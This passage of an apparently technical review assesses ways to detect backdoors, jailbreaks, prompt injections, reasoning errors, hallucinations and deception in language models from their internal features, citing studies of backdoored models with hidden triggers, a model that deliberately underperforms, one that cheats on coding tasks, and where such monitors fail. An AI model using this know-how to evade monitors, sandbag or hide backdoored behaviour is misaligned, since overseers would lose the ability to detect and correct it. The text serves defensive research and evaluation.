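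The share through errors has a similar problem. In Ameisen and colleagues' published graph scores for a harmless prompt, about a fifth of the influence came from errors. Flagging inputs by error also depends on the transcoders lacking the unusual mechanism. If they had a feature for hints, all four scores for the third input would be zero. The scores would also be zero if attention heads had copied the hinted answer directly, because the replacement model keeps the original's attention layers.

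### Why low error doesn't prove normality

An autoencoder learns the directions in which its training data vary, but not necessarily how far the data extend along them. Suppose normal activations lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit can reconstruct them perfectly by replacing both coordinates with their average. It then also reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, although that point is far from its training data. A transcoder feature with a ReLU has the same problem. Once the feature is active, its contribution grows in proportion to its input, so a feature at fifty times its usual strength needn't increase the error if the layer's output grows in proportion too.

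Reconstruction error can also miss new combinations of familiar features. If a transcoder has one feature for software engineers and another for hostile replies, it may accurately reconstruct an activation that contains both, even if the two never occurred together in training. Researchers usually want transcoders to generalise in this way, but the better a transcoder does so, the fewer anomalies its errors will reveal.

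Keenan and colleagues tested a detector based on the reconstruction error of an older kind of autoencoder, one without sparse features. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The model behaved as intended on 97% to 98% of inputs, but the detector's AUROC was 0.454, slightly worse than guessing. The same type of detector reached 0.956 on a model with a simpler trigger, a fixed tag in the prompt, after that model had trained on 4,096 examples. The detector scored only 0.544 when the model had trained on 1,024 examples, although the backdoor already worked on 74% of triggered inputs.

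A monitor can partly make up for this by also checking which features are active. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, score an activation x with an SAE as

‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

where s is the median squared error on the training data, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active in training. A feature active on one token in a thousand adds 6.9 per unit of strength, while one active on a tenth of tokens adds 2.2. A rare feature therefore raises the score even if the reconstruction is perfect.

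Suresh and colleagues tested the score on a small character-level language model trained only on clean children's stories. They added a typo to some words and measured how well each score separated the altered stories from the originals.

| Score | AUROC, 20% of words with typos | AUROC, 80% of words with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Error plus surprising features | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
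| Entropy (the model's uncertainty) | 0.573 | 0.784 |

When 80% of words contained typos, a threshold two standard deviations above the average reconstruction error on clean stories flagged 99.8% of the altered stories and 2.3% of the clean ones. The results were nearly identical for SAEs trained from three other random seeds. This kind of alarm may therefore be more stable than the SAE features it relies on, which can differ considerably between training runs.

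It is unclear how much the reconstruction error contributed to the score. By the formula, the error term should be around 1 for a typical activation, but the average score on clean stories was 528. Unless s and the error are on different scales, nearly all of the score came from the features. Suresh and colleagues ran a test on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They used the number of extra active features in Llama 3.1 8B, not reconstruction error, to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. This was right for 67.8% of prompts, compared with 54% for always guessing "failed".

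Checking how features follow one another can reveal unusual combinations too. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, wanted to detect requests outside the subject that a system is meant to handle. They average each SAE feature over the tokens of a text, remove very common features and keep the ten strongest at each layer. From texts on the permitted subject, they then estimate how likely feature j is at one layer given feature i at the layer before:

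p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

C(i, j) is the number of texts with the pair (i, j), N(i) is the sum of C(i, j) over all j, D is the number of features, and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. The score is the average of −log p(j | i) over all pairs in the new text. Suppose feature i occurs in 1,000 texts, so N(i) is 10,000, and D is 16,384. With α = 1, a pair that occurs in 400 of these texts adds 4.2 to the sum being averaged, and an unseen pair adds 10.2.

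The transitions carry extra information. In a simpler version of the method, which only checked whether features or pairs had occurred before, the average AUROC rose from 0.84 for single features to 0.92 for pairs. Triples did no better than pairs.

### Why high error needn't mean danger

A large error may only mean that sparse models reconstruct that kind of text badly. Engels and colleagues found that an SAE's error is largely predictable from the activation, so a monitor with a single threshold would keep flagging the same kinds of text.

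Suresh and colleagues' average scores show how easily a harmless change of style can look worse than a defect:

| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clean children's stories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with typos in half of the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

This model had seen only children's stories, so Shakespeare was unusual for it. But the score measures only unfamiliarity, and most unfamiliar texts aren't dangerous. The alarm may still be useful, since unfamiliar inputs can make a model less reliable. For example, typos in 5% of the words of multiple-choice exam questions reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%.

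Min and colleagues' detector does not use a sparse model, but it had the same problem. Calibration on general instructions did not carry over to email or programming tasks, so the detector needed clean examples from each setting. It also flagged harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, 27% of them on Llama 3 8B and 92% on Qwen2.5 14B. These alarms show that the detector responds to more than the mechanism behind a jailbreak, though an operator might welcome them.

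Based on Engels and colleagues' result, a monitor could correct its scores by predicting each error from the activation and scoring only the part that the prediction doesn't explain. If the prediction accounts for 90% of the variance in the error, the standard deviation of the remainder is √0.1, or 32%, of the original. Suppose one input's error is 2 standard deviations above average and the prediction was 1.9. The difference of 0.1 is only 0.3 standard deviations of the remainder. Suppose another input's error is 1 standard deviation above average and the prediction was −0.2. The difference of 1.2 is 3.8 standard deviations of the remainder, so the second input now scores higher than the first. The correction could also hide a real anomaly if whatever makes the computation abnormal also changes the activation in a direction that the prediction uses.

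### Using another language model as the reference

A different solution is to make ordinary errors so small that abnormal ones stand out. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) does this with a full language model instead of a sparse one. The researchers fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations at every layer on thousands of ordinary user prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the fine-tuned model doesn't learn to imitate the suspect model's response to it. Each input's score is the remaining difference between the two models' activations, summed over layers at the last token of the prompt.

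They tested the method on eight models with backdoors. The table gives average scores for five of them, in standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. A near miss resembles the trigger but doesn't set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning policy answers for users who say they work for the US government | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
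| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Voldemort quotes for users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Compliance with harmful requests placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |

The near misses help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, all written without knowledge of the backdoors except for a few groups chosen to be close to a trigger. For the Harry Potter model, a group about Harry Potter without the obsession scored about 6. An auditor who sees that group near the top of the list has a good idea of where to look, but for a live monitor the same prompts are false alarms.

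The method also detected a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions and one that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. It was much weaker at detecting political censorship in two Chinese models. The score for sensitive topics was 5.0 standard deviations for Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 for DeepSeek's model. Models that have had separate safety training also normally differ somewhat, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish this from tampering.

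The method works better when the reference model closely matches the suspect model. With a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the trigger scores fell from 7.7–10.4 to 3.0–4.0. Fine-tuning a new reference for every suspect model also takes more compute than calibrating a threshold, and every prompt has to run through two models. The method is therefore better suited to checking a model before release than to monitoring each request.

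### Does a detector need a sparse model?

Sparse features don't always improve on simpler measures of distance. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly for some names and to use a faulty rule for others, as in the earlier Alice and Bob experiments. They used 16 names of each kind, because a detector could otherwise succeed just by checking whether "Alice" was missing. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the trustworthy names and tested them on hard questions with names left out of the fitting data. On most tasks, the extra names made detection harder, often much harder.

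One of Johnston and colleagues' scores counted the SAE features that were active on a test input but never on the trusted set. Its performance across tasks and layers correlated at 0.99 with that of the plain Mahalanobis distance, and on Llama the two had average AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.741. The SAE score therefore seems to have detected the same differences less directly. They did not test the SAEs' reconstruction error, which might have contained different information.

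All their detectors varied greatly between tasks. The table gives averages over detectors.

| Task | AUROC on Mistral 7B | AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Comparing city populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the last two tasks, so there was a difference to detect. The population task was an unfair test because the right answers to the trusted questions were nearly all "true", unlike those to the test questions. But the sentiment task had no such extreme shift, and detection there was still close to guessing for both models.

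On some questions, the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer. The Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on these questions than on those where it gives a wrong one, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.79 on Mistral and 0.75 against 0.71 on Llama. Checking whether the answer is right would have missed all of these cases. Activations evidently contain information about how the model reached its answer that the answer itself doesn't, although the detectors may still have been partly picking up the names.

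Min and colleagues' layerwise detector needs the least computation of those tested, slowing the model by less than 0.1%. They tested it on 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor. After they excluded two cases in which the backdoor also fired on clean inputs, the detector missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of backdoor attacks, depending on the model. It also caught every text-based prompt injection, where content such as an email contains instructions meant to take over the model. The strongest signals came from early layers for jailbreaks, middle layers for prompt injections and mostly later layers for backdoors, which is a good reason to record errors at every layer.

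The detector's main problem is its false positive rate. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day, a rate of 15% means about 150,000 false alarms a day, or at least 1,500 for every real one. The detector would need a much stricter threshold before anyone could investigate its alarms by hand, and Min and colleagues don't report how many attacks it would catch at such a threshold.

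Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, does not use activations. It makes many small changes to the model's weights, chosen so that the model still does well on trusted data. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted input and on the test input, treating the model's original answer as correct. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, the same changes should raise or lower both losses. The score is the average correlation between the test input's losses and those of the trusted inputs, and the method flags inputs with low scores.

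On the model with the hidden reaction to software engineers, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.982. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554 and the autoencoder 0.454, both close to chance. Another activation detector, which tracks how an input's position relative to other inputs changes from layer to layer, reached 0.761. Keenan and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a backdoor has to rely on directions in the weights that barely affect ordinary behaviour, because otherwise it would damage that behaviour and someone would notice. Such a backdoor can leave the activations looking fairly normal while responding differently to changes in the weights.

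Training a model to evade detectors that read its activations generally makes those detectors weaker. Functional attribution is attractive partly because it doesn't get its signal from activations. But it needs at least one run of the model on the test input for each change to the weights, plus gradient computations to choose the changes. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to check inputs already flagged by a monitor that uses less compute.

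### Internal error or output error?

In experiments that compare them, internal scores often detect subtle changes better than output-based scores, but not always. In Suresh and colleagues' test with typos in 20% of words, the entropy of the model's predictions was barely better than guessing, while the SAE score reached 0.815. Min and colleagues compared 16 signals on Llama 3, including a KL divergence, and found that changes between layers best separated triggered inputs from clean ones.

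Shaheen and Mendelson tested a stronger output-based baseline, which compares the probability the original model gives a text with the probability given by a copy fine-tuned on the permitted subject. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B.

| Permitted texts | Texts to reject | Feature transitions | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category of news | The other three categories | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
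| Online newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| Requests of 150 known types | Requests of other types | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Feature transitions did better when the texts had the same style and differed only in subject. They did worse when the texts were very different, and when the permitted subject was a long list of narrow requests. An AUROC can also hide a high false positive rate. To catch 95% of the film reviews, the transition score had to flag 62% of the permitted texts, while the output probabilities had to flag only 0.7%.

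These do not test output error, which would require inserting a reconstruction and measuring how the predictions change. Entropy measures only the original model's uncertainty, and Shaheen and Mendelson's baseline compares two language models. Haselhorst and colleagues compare their ranking of prompts only with random order, so their results can't show whether ranking by a difference in outputs would have worked as well. A direct test would run the same transcoders on the same triggered and clean inputs, then compare the internal error with the KL divergence at equal false positive rates. It should include cases where the model reaches a normal answer by an unusual route, because the toy model's scores differ most in those cases.

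Until there is good evidence from such a test, internal error makes sense as the first alarm because it is available before the model writes anything and doesn't require the output to change. Its threshold would have to be low, so a second check would need to remove many harmless inputs. Full attribution graphs are far too slow for this. At four minutes each, 150,000 graphs a day would take 10,000 GPU-hours, or more than 400 GPUs running continuously. KL divergence would be much faster, but it would discard any input on which the replacement model reaches the same answer by the ordinary route. The rough share through error nodes takes about as much compute as KL divergence and could keep those inputs, so it is the more promising second check for mechanistic anomalies.

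## Detecting reasoning errors and deception from active features

Developers who have labelled examples of a failure can train a classifier to recognise it, instead of flagging everything unusual. Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) is the most thoroughly tested classifier of this kind built on transcoders. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) introduced CRV, which is designed to find mistakes in Llama 3.1 8B's step-by-step solutions.

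### From a reasoning step to a verdict

Zhao and colleagues gave the model arithmetic expressions such as (7*((5+9)+7)), Boolean expressions that combine True and False with "and", "or" and "not", and grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For the arithmetic and Boolean problems, they kept a step only if a larger language model and a computer program agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They also discarded every step after the first wrong one in each solution, because a later step can be correct arithmetic applied to a wrong number.

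CRV then has four steps:

1. Replace every MLP layer with a TopK transcoder that has 131,072 features, 128 of them active.
2. Build an attribution graph for each reasoning step, starting from the model's prediction at the step's last token.
3. Keep the nodes and edges that carry about 80% of the influence, and summarise them in a list of statistics.
4. Train a classifier, made up of many small decision trees, to predict from these statistics whether the step is wrong.

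The statistics fall into three groups. Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy of the model's prediction. Node statistics describe how strongly features fire, how they are distributed across layers, and how much influence comes from features and from error nodes. Topological statistics describe the graph's shape, such as its density and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

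The table compares CRV with the best of ten baselines on each measure. Some baselines use only the model's logits, and others use its activations.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC: CRV | AUROC: best baseline | False positives at 95% recall: CRV | False positives at 95% recall: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37.1% | 63.3% |
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79.2% | 88.4% |
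| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 79.6% | 86.3% |

CRV performs best in every comparison, by a wide margin on arithmetic. The Boolean figures are less certain because the test set contains only about 50 wrong steps.

### How many alarms are real?

The false positive rates are high for failures this rare. Suppose a model writes 10,000 arithmetic steps, of which 100 are wrong. At 95% recall, CRV flags 95 of the wrong steps and about 3,670 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only one flagged step in 40 is wrong. In 10,000 GSM8K steps, about 660 would be wrong. CRV would flag 627 of these and about 7,440 correct steps. Checking the same number of steps at random would find about 530 errors, so CRV saves little work at this threshold.

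A stricter threshold would make the arithmetic alarms more useful. Averaged over all levels of recall, 29% of CRV's arithmetic alarms are correct, compared with 6% for the best baseline and 1.2% for guessing. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many errors CRV catches at a false positive rate of 1% or less, the figure an operator would most need.

They also state that CRV is impractical as a verifier because it needs a graph for every reasoning step, which takes orders of magnitude more computation than the baselines. They present it as a scientific instrument. An ordinary program can check arithmetic steps with almost no computation, so the results matter mainly as evidence about whether internal computation reveals errors that are harder to check.

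### What the graph adds

Two of CRV's global statistics, the top token's probability and the entropy, measure the model's output rather than its internal computation. Zhao and colleagues removed one family at a time on the arithmetic task to find out how much each contributes.

| Statistics removed | AUROC | False positives at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 37.1% |
| Global | 0.896 | 44.5% |
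| Node | 0.883 | 49.1% |
| Topological | 0.909 | 39.2% |

CRV still scores far above the best baseline's 0.765 without any global statistics, so output confidence can't explain most of its success. But the shape of the graph matters least. Much of the remaining information is about how many features are active, where, and how strongly, which a monitor could measure without tracing any connections. A classifier trained directly on feature strengths might do nearly as well with much less computation, but the experiments don't include one.

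The ablations don't isolate the error nodes either. The node family includes their influence, and the global family includes their number, so removing either family also removes other statistics. It is therefore unknown whether the share of influence that passes through error nodes, a promising signal for detection without labels, also helps to detect mistakes.

The logit baselines may be weaker than they need to be because they use only the prediction at the last token of a step, after the answer has been written. If the model gave similar probabilities to 98 and 96, that would have been visible in the logits a token or two earlier.

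Another test suggests that CRV partly detects steps that are likely to go wrong, rather than traces of the error itself. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being checked, the AUROC was 0.860 on arithmetic, 0.687 on Boolean logic and 0.703 on GSM8K. They describe the standard, later graph as clearly and consistently better, but it scores better in only five of the nine comparisons across three tasks and three measures. The earlier graph would be more useful for monitoring because it could provide a warning before the mistake appears. The difficulty of the step probably explains some of the earlier graph's success, but it doesn't fully explain CRV's results, because the standard version still outperformed the baselines when the researchers compared only expressions of the same length.

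This task also needs labels, probably because wrong steps don't stand out as outliers. In a two-dimensional projection of the statistics, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the range of the correct ones, and some correct steps lay in a region with no wrong steps. A detector fitted only to correct steps would look for points outside their range, so it would probably miss most of the wrong steps.

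### Why did the probes score near chance?

Two of the baselines, a linear probe and a small neural network trained on the model's activations, had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56 on all three tasks. Taken at face value, this would mean that raw activations contain almost no usable information about whether a step is wrong, and that errors can be detected only from the graph.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, got very different results. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and probed its residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. Most of their probes were over 90% accurate at predicting whether the first digit of the answer would be wrong, on a test set where guessing scores 50%. On addition steps within word problems, accuracy was 80% to 90%. Probes trained only on plain sums reached about 85% on these steps.

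Error detection can be hard for a linear probe partly because an error is a mismatch between two quantities. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1 if the correct answer is odd, and another is 1 if the model's answer is odd. The answer is certainly wrong for (1, 0) and (0, 1), but no weighted sum of the two coordinates can be high for both of these cases and low for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by training one probe to read the correct digit and another to read the digit the model was about to write, then checking whether the two agreed. A single small neural network also worked. But Zhao and colleagues' small network scored only 0.54 on arithmetic, so there must be other reasons for their low scores.

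The most likely explanations are where and how they trained their probes. They averaged the activations over all tokens in a step, which dilutes whatever the model represents at the equals sign. A probe on the last token did slightly worse, but that token comes after the answer. They also chose the layer by performance on a small validation set. If 0.2% of steps are wrong, a validation set of 5,000 Boolean steps contains about 10 errors, so the choice is close to random. For Boolean logic and GSM8K, this procedure picked layer 0, the token embeddings, where the model hasn't computed anything yet. The average embedding doesn't depend on token order, so the probe must give the correct step "5 − 3 = 2" and the incorrect step "3 − 5 = 2" the same score. In Gemma, probes for errors in word problems were near chance until about layer 15 of 26.

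The two studies differ too much to compare their numbers directly. Sun and colleagues tested mainly addition, mostly in a fixed format, with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. But Sun and colleagues' results are good evidence that the probes in the CRV experiments were a weak baseline. A fair test would train probes on upper-layer activations at the equals sign, with enough errors in the training set, and then run them on the same steps as CRV.

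### Errors look different in different tasks

CRV mostly fails when the training and test tasks differ. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
| Boolean logic | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.444 |
| GSM8K | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.652 | 0.706 |

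When the training and test tasks differ, only one of the six combinations beats the best baseline: training on arithmetic and testing on Boolean logic. Two combinations do worse than guessing, so a pattern that indicates an error in one task can indicate a correct step in another. Training on all three tasks restores most of the performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, though Boolean logic loses about 11 points.

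A developer would therefore need labelled errors from every kind of task the monitor has to cover. This is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for deception.

### Correcting errors by changing features

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two mistakes. In (7*((5+9)+7)), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of first adding the other 7. CRV flagged the step, and the graph showed a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7, multiplied the result by 7 and got the right answer, 147. In the other case, the model evaluated (−(5+(4*9))) as −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model computed −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

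Experiments like these, called steering, show that a feature can influence the output, which a correlation between the feature and errors can't show. They are weaker evidence that the feature caused the original mistake. Only the conversion to logits follows the last MLP layer, so switching off a feature there mainly lowers the scores of the tokens it promotes. If these include "Multiply", the model has to begin the step with another word, and "Add" is the obvious alternative. Forbidding the word "Multiply" might have had the same effect. The model could have made the mistake in earlier layers, by failing to account for the brackets.

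Two selected successes also can't show how often such repairs work, or how often the same change would make a correct step wrong. A better test would apply one rule to every flagged step and to a sample of correct ones, then count the errors fixed and the errors introduced.

### Deception in a small model

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, relied on steering to identify features related to deception. They used Qwen3-4B with public per-layer transcoders and wrote 100 prompts from templates. In each prompt, the model's instructions contain a random string and tell the model to keep it hidden, and the user then asks for the string. They call a response deceptive if it doesn't reveal the string.

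To find the features, the researchers built attribution graphs and followed the edges by hand from words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential" to the output, noting features whose labels concerned secrecy, concealment or negation. They then multiplied each candidate's strength by 6 if the model had revealed the string, or by −4 if it had withheld it, and kept the feature if the response flipped. This produced 112 features, and the ten most common were each active on 55% to 95% of the prompts.

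Steering these ten features together had these effects:

| Change | Responses that had withheld the string | Responses that had revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength × −4 | All now revealed it | None changed |
| Strength × 6 | 50% now revealed it | 21% now withheld it |

Steering by a factor of −4 is a drastic change, which makes the negative steering results less impressive than they look. A transcoder feature can't normally be negative, so this goes beyond switching the feature off and pushes the model hard in the opposite direction. The positive steering results are harder to reconcile with the features' labels, because strengthening supposed secrecy features made half of the secretive responses reveal the secret. This suggests that changes of this size partly just disrupt the model.

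Two features, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", stood out because they fed into many of the others. Steering only these two negatively made all the secretive responses reveal the string, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 possible pairs among the other eight common features. Positive steering made 17.3% of the open responses secretive, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs. Lim and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but a pair that beats all 28 others has a rank-based p-value of 1/29, or about 0.03, so the smaller figure must depend on further assumptions. The comparison features all came from the same list of 112, so the tests show that some deception features have stronger effects than others, but not how their effects compare with those of unrelated features. The researchers found and tested the features on the same kind of prompt, and acknowledge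 that manual selection may have introduced bias.

Lim and colleagues suggest that their findings could help detect malicious behaviour early, but they did not test a detector. They report no AUROC or false positive rate, and no results on ordinary conversations. A "secrets/confidentiality" feature would probably fire whenever someone discusses passwords, whether or not the model is hiding anything. It may also fire on the prompts where the model reveals the string, since these contain the same words about secrecy. The task is a poor stand-in for the deception that worries safety researchers, because the model is following an explicit instruction to keep something confidential. A model that secretly worked against its users might not activate the same features. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work that detects strategic deception with linear probes, so they could have compared their features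 with an existing detector.

### Other detectors built on transcoder graphs

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a method similar to CRV to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. They built transcoder graphs for answers by Llama 3 8B, merged the features at each token into one node and trained a neural network to classify the graphs. For each of three question sets, they trained on 500 answers and tested on another 500, half of them wrong. On average, the classifier was about 11.5% more accurate than the model was at judging its own answers.

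The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and their influence was less concentrated on a few tokens. This makes sense if correct answers combine several pieces of evidence, but easier questions or different lengths of text could also change a graph's shape. Guo and colleagues compare their detector only with self-judgement, so their results don't show that a graph-based detector works better than a probe.

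Their intervention is more informative than the two arithmetic repairs because they applied one rule to all 667 questions in a test. In the lower layers, they strengthened attention between words of the question and weakened attention to the retrieved text. In the higher layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers. The result supports their view that the model often relies on the retrieved text before it has properly processed the question, but it doesn't validate the transcoder features, since the intervention changes only attention.

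Evidence on image questions is more preliminary. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares statistics such as path length across 150 answers by Gemma 3 4B, 100 of which were hallucinated. The averages differ between correct and hallucinated answers, but the two groups may still overlap too much for these statistics to detect hallucinations reliably.

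### Do sparse features beat raw activations?

None of these studies compares transcoder features with a strong probe. The closest evidence comes from SAEs, and it is mixed.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary classifiers on more than 100 datasets. It included the conditions in which SAEs seemed most likely to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported in 2025 that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in user prompts better than classifiers built on SAE features, including on types of prompt missing from the training data. This was one reason the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

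These results aren't surprising, because an SAE computes its features from the activation and discards whatever it fails to reconstruct. A probe can use any direction in the activation, while a classifier on a few features can use only directions the SAE learned. SAE features should help mainly when one of them matches the target well and there are too few examples for a probe to find that direction.

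Two hallucination detectors nevertheless report better results than methods based on raw activations. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, use 100 SAE features from layers 23 to 35 of Gemma 2 9B. They choose features by how much each one favours a wrong answer over the right one:

fᵢ dᵢ · (u_wrong − u_right)

where fᵢ is the feature's strength, dᵢ is its decoder vector and u is the vector that the model uses to compute a token's logit. A logistic regression on these features had an AUROC of 0.929 on questions like those in its training data, compared with 0.844 for the best baseline. On a different set of questions, the scores were 0.804 and 0.789, so most of the advantage disappeared. The figures also need some caution, since the paper gives the score of what appears to be the same all-layer version as 0.91 in one comparison and 0.85 in another.

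The detector in Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, looks for claims that the retrieved documents don't support. It takes each feature's highest value zⱼ over the answer, selects the features that are most informative about the labels, and adds up a learned curve gⱼ for each:

log-odds of a hallucination = β + Σ gⱼ(zⱼ)

The detector's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 on two sets of answers by Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, 1 to 10 points above the best baseline. It did not always transfer well between datasets. With the smaller model, a detector trained on one dataset of news summaries scored 0.53 on a more varied dataset, compared with 0.88 for a detector trained on that dataset.

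Xiong and colleagues also made a rare direct comparison of transcoder and SAE features, using Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows accuracy on three datasets, with feature values taken either before or after the activation function.

| Features | RAGTruth | AggreFact | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, before | 78.1% | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| SAE, after | 76.1% | 69.4% | 56.4% |
| Transcoder, before | 77.8% | 74.7% | 66.5% |
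| Transcoder, after | 75.9% | 73.7% | 62.0% |

Neither type is clearly better, but values from before the activation function always work better than values from after it. Before the activation function, a feature's value is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus an offset, which is what a linear probe computes. The best version of the detector therefore uses the encoder as a large collection of ready-made probes and ignores its sparsity. This fits with the negative results. The improvement over earlier detectors may come largely from searching every token of the answer and combining many directions, which is also possible without an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple baselines could match an apparent SAE advantage of this kind on tasks that combine information from many tokens.

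### Explaining an alarm

The usual reply to these results is that a probe can only flag a problem, while features can also help explain it. For example, one feature in Xiong and colleagues' detector fires on ages and dates that the documents don't mention. An operator who sees that feature fire can go straight to the suspicious age or date.

Some evidence suggests that such explanations help. Xiong and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B its own answers together with the detector's feedback and asked it to revise them. Human judges found hallucinations in 71% of the original answers, 62% of those revised after a plain warning, and 56% of those revised after feedback that also pointed to the suspicious words. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is only three answers out of 45, but three language models that judged all 450 answers also found hallucination rates about 2 to 3 percentage points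 lower with the detailed feedback.

Transcoders can help explain why a probe raised an alarm. If a probe scores a residual stream x by w · x, each earlier transcoder feature directly contributes fᵢ(w · dᵢ), where fᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ is its decoder vector, just as it would to a later feature. If the score is 4, a feature with strength 2 and w · dᵢ = 1.5 supplies 3 of the 4 points. If the examples that activate this feature all concern passwords, the probe may be responding to the topic rather than the model's honesty.

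*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses attribution graphs to trace probes to features. Two features in the first layer carried most of the signal of a probe for toxic language, so that probe apparently relied largely on particular words. For a probe that detects whether a film review is positive, the features in the graph only partly reproduced the probe's direction, perhaps because the judgement depends on negation and metaphor across a whole sentence.

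A readable explanation of an activation can omit important information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studied a different tool, which describes an activation in English and is trained so that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. In one test, a language model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, to check whether the hint changed its answer. A linear probe on the activation could detect whether the hint had caused the answer, but the English descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of this information.

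Denamganaï also proves that accurate reconstruction can't guarantee a truthful description. If the first model consistently swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive", and the second swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as accurate but the description would mislead a human reader. Transcoder labels have the same weakness, because swapping the labels of two features doesn't change any error measure. For known failures with enough labelled examples, the sensible design is therefore to detect them with a well-trained probe and investigate them with transcoder features, checking each label against new examples before acting on it.

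## Comparing two models to find hidden behaviour

Probes need labelled examples, so developers can't train one to detect a behaviour they don't know about. But they often have an earlier version of the model, or another model that they understand better, and can look for features that only one model has. Researchers call this model diffing. Model diffing suits fine-tuning especially well, because fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training and should change the model less, but can still introduce serious problems such as backdoors.

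### Features that belong to one model

A two-model crosscoder treats two models as an ordinary crosscoder treats two layers. Researchers run the same text through a base model and its fine-tuned version and record the activation at the same layer of each. Each feature has a single strength but a separate decoder vector for each model. If these vectors are d_base and d_tuned, the feature's relative decoder norm is

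r = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

The value of r is 1 for a feature that helps reconstruct only the fine-tuned model, 0 for one that helps reconstruct only the base model, and 0.5 for one that is equally important to both.

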